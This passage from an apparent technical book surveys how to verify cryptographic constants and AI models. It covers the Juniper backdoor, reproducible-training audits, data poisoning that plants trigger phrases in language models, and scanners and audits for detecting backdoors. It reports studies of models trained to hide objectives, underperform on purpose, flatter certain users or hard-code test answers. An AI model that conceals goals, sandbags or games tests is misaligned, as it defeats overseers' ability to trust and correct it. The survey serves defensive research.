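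These reforms all concern people and records, where the evidence was missing. Lipner recommends that a standard contain no constant whose origin its designers can't explain. This is the most useful recommendation for an auditor, who can apply it without deciding whether anyone is lying.

### The constant that someone swapped

A supplier can also lose control of a constant after choosing it. On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices to encrypt traffic between their networks. Juniper said one of the flaws it had found could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt this traffic.

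Researchers began comparing the patched software with earlier versions. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account, reconstructing the history from dozens of releases spanning nearly a decade. ScreenOS had used Dual_EC_DRBG since 2008, with Juniper's own Q instead of the NSA's. In 2012 somebody changed the x-coordinate of that Q.

The ScreenOS self-test ran the generator on a fixed input and compared the result with a stored answer. A new Q gives a different result, so the intruder also replaced the stored answer, and the altered software passed. A test that ships in the same package as the code it checks can catch accidents but gives little protection against somebody who can edit both.

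The altered Q first appeared in releases from August and September 2012 and went unnoticed for more than three years. Users could not detect it by measuring the output, which seems to have been indistinguishable from that of earlier versions to anyone who didn't know the secret number. To confirm that the change mattered, Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q whose number they knew, and decrypted their own test connections. They could not do the same with the intruder's Q, so we can only infer that the intruder knew its number, though the inference is an easy one.

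Juniper had tried to reassure its customers in 2013 by saying that ScreenOS used its own points and passed Dual_EC_DRBG's output through a second generator, so outsiders would never see that output directly. By then the devices were using the intruder's Q, and because of a programming error, the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed the error, as did several experienced researchers who were looking for a bug in that routine.

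The Juniper case weakens an argument for this kind of trapdoor, that only its owner can exploit it. The NSA calls such a weakness NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Dual_EC_DRBG seems to fit, because nobody can compute the number from P and Q. But the intruder didn't need to compute or steal anyone's number. Replacing one constant turned the existing trapdoor into the intruder's own, whether or not anybody held its original key. Building a trapdoor into software without such a generator would generally have taken far more extensive changes, which reviewers would have been more likely to notice.

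An auditor can catch this kind of swap by comparing each constant with a record that the supplier's systems can't alter. Anybody could have checked the NSA's Q against the published standard. Juniper's Q wasn't in any standard, so outsiders could only compare one release with another, and apparently nobody did until Juniper's announcement.

Such a comparison shows whether the constant is the one the supplier meant to ship, but not whether the supplier knows a secret about it. Juniper has never explained how it generated its original Q, despite public questions and a congressional hearing. Its first repair in 2015 put that Q back. If somebody had known the secret number for that Q in 2008, the repair gave them back the trapdoor. Juniper committed to removing the generator only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

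## Checking how a model was trained

A buyer can catch a swap like the one in Juniper's software by hashing a model's weights file and comparing the result with the developer's published hash. But a match doesn't show that the developer made the model as described. Anyone can check the stated origin of the AES S-box by rebuilding the table. To check a model the same way, someone would have to repeat the training and compare billions of weights.

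### What a rerun needs

In each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, and adjusts the weights. To reproduce the final weights, an auditor needs the same code and settings, the same starting weights, and the same text in the same order. The starting weights and the order usually come from a random number generator, so the auditor needs its seed too.

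The seed alone may not be enough to repeat a training run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. The order of the training text can also change with the number of GPUs used. For their own model, they compute each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and they keep the text in the same order however many machines they use.

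Most developers publish too little for anyone to try rerunning the training. The exceptions are "fully open" models, probably the best known being the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the training data, code and logs, along with many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model with 16 billion weights.

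Few outsiders can afford to rerun the full training from these releases. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), reproducing the larger OLMo models is beyond most research groups.

Outsiders have repeated parts of the work. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained a small OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a twentieth of the original amount. They changed 1.8% of the data to run ten experiments, and the resulting model performed reasonably well compared with the original. This is good evidence that the published recipe works, but it can't confirm that the recipe produced one particular set of weights. Similarly, running Kalyna's published method and getting S-boxes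 with the right scores can't confirm that the method produced Kalyna's own S-boxes.

### Why identical runs diverge

Rerunning training on different hardware will normally produce different weights, even with the same data, code and seed. This is because a computer stores most of a model's numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation.

Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Then 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. The sum depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

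GPUs add long lists of numbers by splitting them among thousands of parallel threads and combining the partial sums. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different GPU types split the work differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. Even a single operation may give different results on different chips, because some compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two.

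Each discrepancy is tiny, but the next step starts from slightly different weights, so the gap grows. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and seed and turned on deterministic settings, but models trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU still diverged. Using fewer bits per number makes training cheaper but can make this worse. In *CertiSum* (2026), Rhyner, Gao and colleagues split a model with 8 billion weights across four GPUs instead of two. The change altered 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with the usual 16-bit numbers.

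An auditor can therefore conclude little from a mismatch. A single wrong entry in an AES table would prove an error or tampering, but almost every weight may differ slightly from the original after an honest rerun of a model's training.

### Making a run repeatable

Common training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. *DASH* (2026) reports that this mode reduces training speed by up to 37.9% and is becoming standard practice in industry. The mode helps an auditor only if they have the developer's type of hardware.

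Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed that restriction for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They wrote a library of operations that always add in the same order and round in the same way, on ordinary processors and on both NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. They published a hash for each training step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, so an auditor can replay a step on one machine and compare the result bit for bit.

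Training this way was about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and the team had the resources to train on only a tenth of the text used for the comparable OLMo 2 model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while the OLMo 2 model averaged 31.9. The library is also proprietary, so auditors have to check Gensyn's model with Gensyn's software. This is a milder version of the problem with Juniper's self-test, which shipped in the same package as the code it tested.

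Replaying every step is still a large job. At the speed the team measured on eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and well over two years for all 80,957. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to share the steps. The auditors would need to replay nearly all the steps to rule out a small change. If one step is false, 1,000 auditors who each replay a different random step have a 1.2% chance of finding it.

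Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get exact results with less computation, which works because 4-bit numbers are so short. A GPU usually adds up their products in a 32-bit format with room for 24 significant binary digits. If every partial sum fits, nothing is rounded and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In their tests this was true of 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. Their software checks which results are certain to be exact and recomputes the others by a slower method. They trained an existing model for 200 further steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical weights, though 200 steps is a small fraction of a full run.

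Srivastava and colleagues let the trainer and the auditor use different hardware and correct for the resulting differences. Both machines calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, which usually removes the differences. A difference remains when a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one machine rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

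If training can be repeated exactly, a dispute about it takes little computation to settle. Both sides hash their weights at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the halfway point, then keep halving the range where the disagreement began until one interval remains. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons, and a judge has to rerun only that interval.

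Another approach is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in a neural network and searches a disputed computation for the first operation that exceeds it. With worst-case tolerances derived from the rounding rules, up to 2.4% of simulated attacks on one language model succeeded. Tolerances measured on real GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and stopped every attack. The method added only 0.3% to the response time, but Yao and colleagues tested it on running models, not on training them. Training is harder to check because each step inherits the errors of all earlier ones.

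Most of this work covers training on a fixed set of text. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate their own attempts at a task and a program rewards the good ones. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers have made this stage fully reproducible too, and describes exact repetition as a "tractable engineering problem".

### Checking part of a run

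When repeating a whole training run is impractical, an auditor can repeat samples of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data was used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Storage grows with the number of checkpoints. For OPEN-1B, one checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving one every hundred steps takes about 13 terabytes.

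Because of rounding, the auditor has to allow some distance between the repeated result and the recorded one. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that this tolerance must be larger than honest hardware noise but much smaller than the distance between two independent runs. Forgers can exploit this tolerance, and several groups have shown how to produce records that pass the check with less work than honest training. The original scheme also used a known rule to choose which segments to repeat, so a forger could plan around it.

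Newer schemes choose the segments at random, after the trainer has published a hash that fixes the record. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor repeats k of them, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, put the chance of catching at least one at

1 − (1 − s)^k

or more. With a tenth of the segments fabricated, 44 draws give a 99% chance. With one segment in a thousand, the same 44 draws give about 4%. Spot-checks are therefore good at exposing a trainer who skipped much of the work, and poor at exposing one who interfered briefly.

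Nguyen and colleagues also compared statistics of each submitted run with those of a reference run by the auditor. The comparison exposed strong tampering that affected every step, but none of the statistical detectors they tried could recognise a fabricated run that copied its statistics from a real one, and only repeating the computation did. Their networks were tiny, and because of the reference run, the procedure takes more computation than training the model again.

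*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses trainers willing to use extra computation to hide what a model learned from. Its method relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. For each checkpoint, the auditor samples the text that the trainer says came just before it and compares the model's error on that sample with its error on text held out of training. If the trainer skipped some of the claimed text or invented the checkpoint, the advantage is weaker or missing. Sampling 1% of the data was enough for this test.

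This test can't reveal undisclosed extra text, because the auditor has none of it to try, but retraining the affected segment can. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, the retrained weights were visibly further from the reported ones than hardware noise would explain. But the auditor has to pick the right segment, and Choi and colleagues state that their method can't detect small additions or planted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance.

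### Cryptographic proofs of training

In principle, a trainer could attach to each training step a proof that it followed the rules, which anyone could verify quickly without repeating the step. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer wouldn't have to reveal the data or the weights, which would suit companies that refuse to show either to an auditor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a trainer could also prove that a hidden dataset produced a hidden model, and later use more proofs to answer auditors' questions about both.

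The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. According to published figures, Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 15 to 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a faster system, zkDL, which takes less than a second per step for a simpler network with 10 million weights. At these speeds, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took would take between under a day and more than two years, even for these networks, which are about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reduces the task by proving only fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and only the kind that adjusts a small set of added weights.

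*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger models by proving a finished model's test score instead of how it was trained. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the finished weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score those weights achieve on them, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The proof gives no protection against a trapdoor unless the auditor's texts happen to contain the trigger.

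Most of these proofs also don't match real training, because they cover a version of the calculation rounded to whole numbers, while GPUs use the approximate arithmetic described above. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) constructed what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which both sides calculate approximately. The result is so far theoretical.

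| Method | What it confirms | Largest model tested (weights) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step, bit for bit | 1.6 billion | Training about 5 times slower |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Steps repeated on another maker's GPUs | 8 billion | 12–77% more time per step |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A whole run, using rounding logs | 117 million | 1.2–1.7 times the training time for each side |
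| Nguyen and colleagues | Random segments | 500,000 | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining |
| Choi and colleagues | Use of the claimed data | 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus any segments repeated |
| Kaizen | Every step, by proof | About 10 million | 15–22 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

The methods that confirm the training itself work only on models far smaller than the largest, and those that need less computation confirm less. For now, an auditor of a large commercial model would have to settle for replaying selected training steps exactly, on hardware like the developer's and with the developer's cooperation.

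### The choices that remain

Even if the auditor repeats the whole run and every weight matches, the trainer still chose what to run. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from a hash of all the training data together with a 32-bit number, so changing one document reshuffles everything. But the trainer picks the number, which allows 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) runs on the same data.

A trainer could in theory try many training seeds and publish the one with a convenient property, just as one could with the seeds for elliptic curves. But testing each training seed requires a training run, whereas a curve can be tested in a fraction of a second. At Olmo 3's prices, trying all 2^32 seeds would cost about $12 quadrillion. A trainer who can afford 1,000 runs has only about ten bits of freedom in choosing the seed, however long it is.

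Choices made in the later stages of training take less time to vary. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the main training of their model and nine on the stages after it, and they ran each of those later stages several times with different settings. This is normal practice, but it gives a trainer many finished models to choose from. Rounding logs also give the trainer some freedom. For a small language model, Srivastava and colleagues found that the auditor had to copy about 21 of the trainer's rounding decisions per step, so a trainer who knew the auditor's hardware could in theory choose among 2^21 outcomes for even a single step. They argue that this isn't enough control to plant a chosen trapdoor, since changing the order of the data alters a model far more. That seems right, although they call for more study.

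An auditor can keep the trainer from choosing the seed by taking it from a public source of randomness after the trainer has committed to the data. This matters because theorists have shown that tampered random choices can hide a trapdoor. Donaghy and colleagues used 42, a popular choice among programmers, so there is at least little reason to suspect that they searched long for it.

The training data are much harder to constrain. For OPEN-1B, the team kept educational web pages with a quality score of at least 3 and code files of up to one megabyte. Both limits are sensible, but nobody would have objected to slightly different ones. A trainer who can include or omit each of 32 unremarkable documents has 2^32 possible runs to choose from, and OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents. The number of possible runs hardly matters, though, because a malicious trainer who controls the data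 doesn't need to find a run that happens to give the desired result.

### Poisoned data

If the training data contain examples that teach a model a trapdoor, a faithful rerun will reproduce the trapdoor. The hashes will match, and the origin claim will be true.

Very few training examples may be enough to plant a trapdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models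 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

These results suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of documents the attacker controls, rather than on their percentage of the data, which people had generally assumed and which would make large models safer. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents also mattered when they fine-tuned existing models to drop their safety training in response to a trigger. They did not test models above 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trapdoor.

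Sampling the data would be unlikely to turn up so few documents. If someone had slipped 250 into OPEN-1B's dataset, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Someone other than the trainer could also plant them, because much of the text in these datasets comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An honest developer could then ship a model with a trapdoor that only an outsider knows how to use. Donaghy and colleagues took their text from four existing collections and relied mainly on the compilers' filtering, so their replay begins only after the stage at which an outsider could have interfered.

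A confirmed training record still rules out a trapdoor that came from undisclosed data, and it gives the auditor a complete list of documents to search. But the auditor has to recognise harmful text in those documents, and *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

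## Searching a trained model for a planted trapdoor

A faithful training record can't rule out a trapdoor, and most buyers never get such a record, so they have to examine the finished weights. Analysts of the Russian S-box could examine the finished table well because they had a formula for what a random table looks like.

Nobody has a comparable formula for trained networks. The weights depend on the network's design, the data, the settings and the random seed, and an honest developer can choose all of these in many ways. Even networks that always give the same output can have different weights files, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the output. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent orders, which is more than 10^2567.

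Auditors therefore lack a reference distribution, a description of what clean models of the same kind look like, and have to approximate one from examples. They collect or train clean models, often add models in which they have planted trapdoors, and look for measurements that separate clean models from those with trapdoors.

A scanner built this way measures how much a suspect model differs from the clean samples, which may not represent all clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe differed from the samples'. After Khilar rescaled the measurements, the scanner flagged none of the six, but another honest developer's models may differ from the samples in some other way.

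### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence from models that testers knew to contain or lack a trapdoor comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models built for TrojAI. About half contain trapdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The models range from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights.

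NIST gave the competing teams some models to learn from and withheld the rest. It then ran the teams' detection programs on the withheld models without an internet connection. The main score was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUC doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because both depend on how suspicious a model has to look before the auditor flags it.

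The teams converged on two approaches. One, trigger reconstruction, works backwards from the misbehaviour. For each label an image classifier can give, the program starts with a meaningless patch and gradually adjusts its pixels until adding the patch makes the model give almost any picture that label. A clean model usually needs a large patch, so if a small one is enough for some label, that patch may be a trigger.

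Weight classification examines a model's weights without needing to run the model. The program summarises each layer's weights with statistics, such as the mean and the largest value, many of which don't depend on the order of the units. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the summaries of models already known to be clean or to contain a trapdoor. The table compares the best reconstruction result with one team's weight classifier in five rounds of the competition.

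| Task of the models under test | AUC, trigger reconstruction | AUC, weight classification |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Weight classification is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it gets worse as models grow, probably because a trapdoor in a large model can consist of many tiny changes. Khilar cites a study of language models in which the AUC of such a classifier fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. Trigger reconstruction was less affected by model size, but it takes far more computation and assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same.

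The results also depend on how the testers made the models. They trained each one from scratch where they could, which gave the clean models widely varying weights. This was too expensive for language models, so they fine-tuned public ones. An auditor who has the public original can subtract its weights and study only the difference, which makes the problem much easier, but a model trained from scratch has no original to subtract.

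### Clean models that look tampered with

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Some came from badly trained models, because a model that keeps mislabelling one category can look as if it has a trigger. Others came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If the cows in a model's training images are mainly in fields, the model may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass could then make it label an image "cow" when there is no cow in it. A reconstruction program may find this patch and report it as a trigger, although nobody planted it.

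An attacker could exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, so the alarm isn't really false for someone deciding whether to use the model. But it doesn't show that the supplier was dishonest, because a scanner can't distinguish the shortcut from a planted trigger. TrojAI's testers tried to reduce this problem by making their clean models as accurate and robust as they could, but auditors can't do that with the models that suppliers send them.

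### Trapdoors of an unfamiliar kind

A detector trained on examples may recognise only similar ones. To test this, the TrojAI evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Most of the good detectors did clearly worse outside their own round. One group's entries transferred better with each successive round, so experience with more kinds of trapdoor seems to help. Several entries also scored very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones, a sign that they had overfitted the examples.

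The competition's 2024 round on language models shows how fragile a high score can be. Four teams achieved a perfect AUC, but the hidden test set had only 12 models. The testers had included tampered models only if their triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tried the four teams' detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing.

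In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, a similar change lowered a typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Nobody could have predicted from the original scores which detectors would hold up.

### Reconstructing a phrase

Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but it can't move partway from one word to another. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a three-token trigger has about 119 trillion possibilities. In an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, a search adapted from the image methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, which Khilar notes was no better than trying random sentences.

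Researchers have since found ways to narrow the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training data. Models with planted trapdoors seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, collects its output, and picks out suspicious fragments.

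The scanner then tries each fragment as a trigger. It checks whether the model attends mainly to the fragment, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the output becomes much more predictable, as it would if a trigger always led to the same response. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 study that reviews such defences, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had a fixed response to the trigger and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models had varied output because they wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

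The detection rate is impressive for a method that assumes no knowledge of the trigger, but the 13 clean models are too few to give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about half the time.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report only weak evidence of memorisation in a trapdoor they trained themselves. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models.

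### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar reconstructs triggers without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the public model that the supplier fine-tuned, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The auditor subtracts the public model's weights from the suspect's, then calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary in the early layers. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular word, the effect on that word should be unusually large.

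Ranking the tokens by this raw score doesn't work, because the ranking mostly reflects the public model. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average score in the clean versions. This resembles the anomaly scores for S-boxes, except that it uses a handful of samples instead of the exact formula.

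In one test the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among the 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the trapdoors for the main test. For all 14 ordinary trapdoors, in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

Even a clean model has a top-ranked token, though, so finding the right word in a model known to have a trapdoor is easier than deciding whether a model has one. The experiments also used a synthetic task, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights.

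### Examining activations

In a third family of tests, researchers run the model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one, researchers average the activations for inputs with the trigger and subtract the average for inputs without it. The result is a direction, and they can measure how far the activations for any new input lie along it.

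Reese and colleagues trained probes to detect trapdoors in 40 TrojAI language models. Using the best layer each time, the probes distinguished triggered inputs from others with an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for models trained to give the planted response right after the trigger, and 0.865 for models where the response could come anywhere later. But they needed the trigger to train the probes, which an auditor doesn't have.

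A 2024 experiment partly avoided this problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes built from generic pairs of contrasting statements, without the trigger, detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Such probes could help monitor a model in use, but they are less helpful before purchase because they can react only if somebody happens to enter the trigger.

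Haselhorst and colleagues lack a reference distribution, so they make a reference from the suspect model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for places where the activations differ.

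The disagreement is greatest on the trigger but extends to related topics. One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user wrote obsessively about the series. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, though far less. An auditor who sees several Harry Potter prompts near the top of the list can then search for the trigger among similar prompts.

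The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and compared the ranking with the true trigger. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for the eight planted trapdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, against 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. This is good evidence that the method ranks groups related to the trigger higher than chance would. It doesn't give a detection rate, because some group will rank first even when the model is clean. The researchers made sure that the pool contained a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

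Even a correct detection may not show how the trapdoor works. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features responded to the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Similarly, when Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trapdoor still worked 97% of the time. So an auditor can't assume that removing the part of a model that reveals a trapdoor will remove the trapdoor.

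### Questioning the model

Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs have to elicit the hidden behaviour or get the model to reveal it. One method that takes little compute is to repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as the next input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that triggers appeared in 2.16% of these rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. In clean models, the loops gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, one of them because the model included "surveillance cameras" in a list of uses for image recognition.

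These are rates per round, and an audit takes many rounds. If the rounds were independent, an auditor would need about 137 for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger. Over 137 rounds, a clean model would have about a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would also have trouble recognising it among so much ordinary text.

Skilled people can do much better than a fixed procedure. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. But in a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that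 deliberately underperformed on tests.

Blind audits are realistic, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

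With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool automatically generated many raw text passages for the model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best text-based tools.

One of the behaviours works much like a trigger, in that the model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the text included users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. Microsoft's scanner also relies on the fact that a model may reproduce the examples that taught it the behaviour.

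How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the agent's tools. Across all the tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent could also miss a behaviour when it had evidence of it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. One tool identified features about competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

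These rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a clean model, because all 56 models had something to find. With ten guesses per investigation, it would presumably have reported something in a clean model too.

### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

In most of these experiments, a large share of the models had trapdoors. That makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. Suppose that a scanner detects 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 is tampered with. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true share. If an auditor scans 100,000 models, the expected results are:

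| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged model has been tampered with is

95 / 5,090 ≈ 1.9%.

Had half the models been tampered with, as in TrojAI, the same scanner's alarms would have been right 95% of the time.

The scan is still useful because it cuts the number of models that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 5,000. If the scan works by reconstructing triggers, it also gives the auditor a candidate phrase or patch to try on each flagged model, which makes many false alarms easy to dismiss. A weight classifier gives only a score, so the auditor has to start the investigation from scratch.

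For at least half of the alarms in this example to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 1,050. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need to run the scanner on about 3,150 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft had 13 clean models, and Khilar's comparison of false alarms used six.

The value of a pass depends on how well the scanner detects the trapdoors people actually plant. In the example, if it catches 95% of them, a pass lowers the chance of tampering from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. If it catches only 20%, a pass lowers the chance only to about one in 1,190.

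### Planted tests and determined opponents

The researchers in these experiments could calculate a detection rate only because they or their colleagues had planted the trapdoors and so knew the correct answers. But that rate applies to trapdoors made in the same way, which may be easier to find than a careful opponent's. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning, the method they used to create hidden behaviours, changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. TrojAI's main language-model test included only trapdoors that worked almost every time.

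People who plant trapdoors as test cases are also usually not trying to evade detection. A malicious trainer can run every public scanner on a model before releasing it, just as the designer of a doctored S-box can check it against every published attack. When Khilar tried to defeat the weight-reading method, it recovered no triggers from some of the resulting models, although it had found all 14 in the main test. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one countermeasure against their own method and found that the countermeasure couldn't hide the trapdoor without weakening it. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attempt by the method's inventors.

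Planted cases are therefore more useful for rejecting a test than for certifying one. A scanner that misses simple trapdoors will probably miss sophisticated ones too, but one that catches all the simple ones may still miss the sophisticated ones. Auditors can keep some of their tests and sample models secret, as NIST did with its hidden models. This helps against an opponent who adjusts a trapdoor until it passes the known tests, but not against a trapdoor that no feasible test can detect. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks can contain such a trapdoor.

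## What theory says about inspecting a trained model

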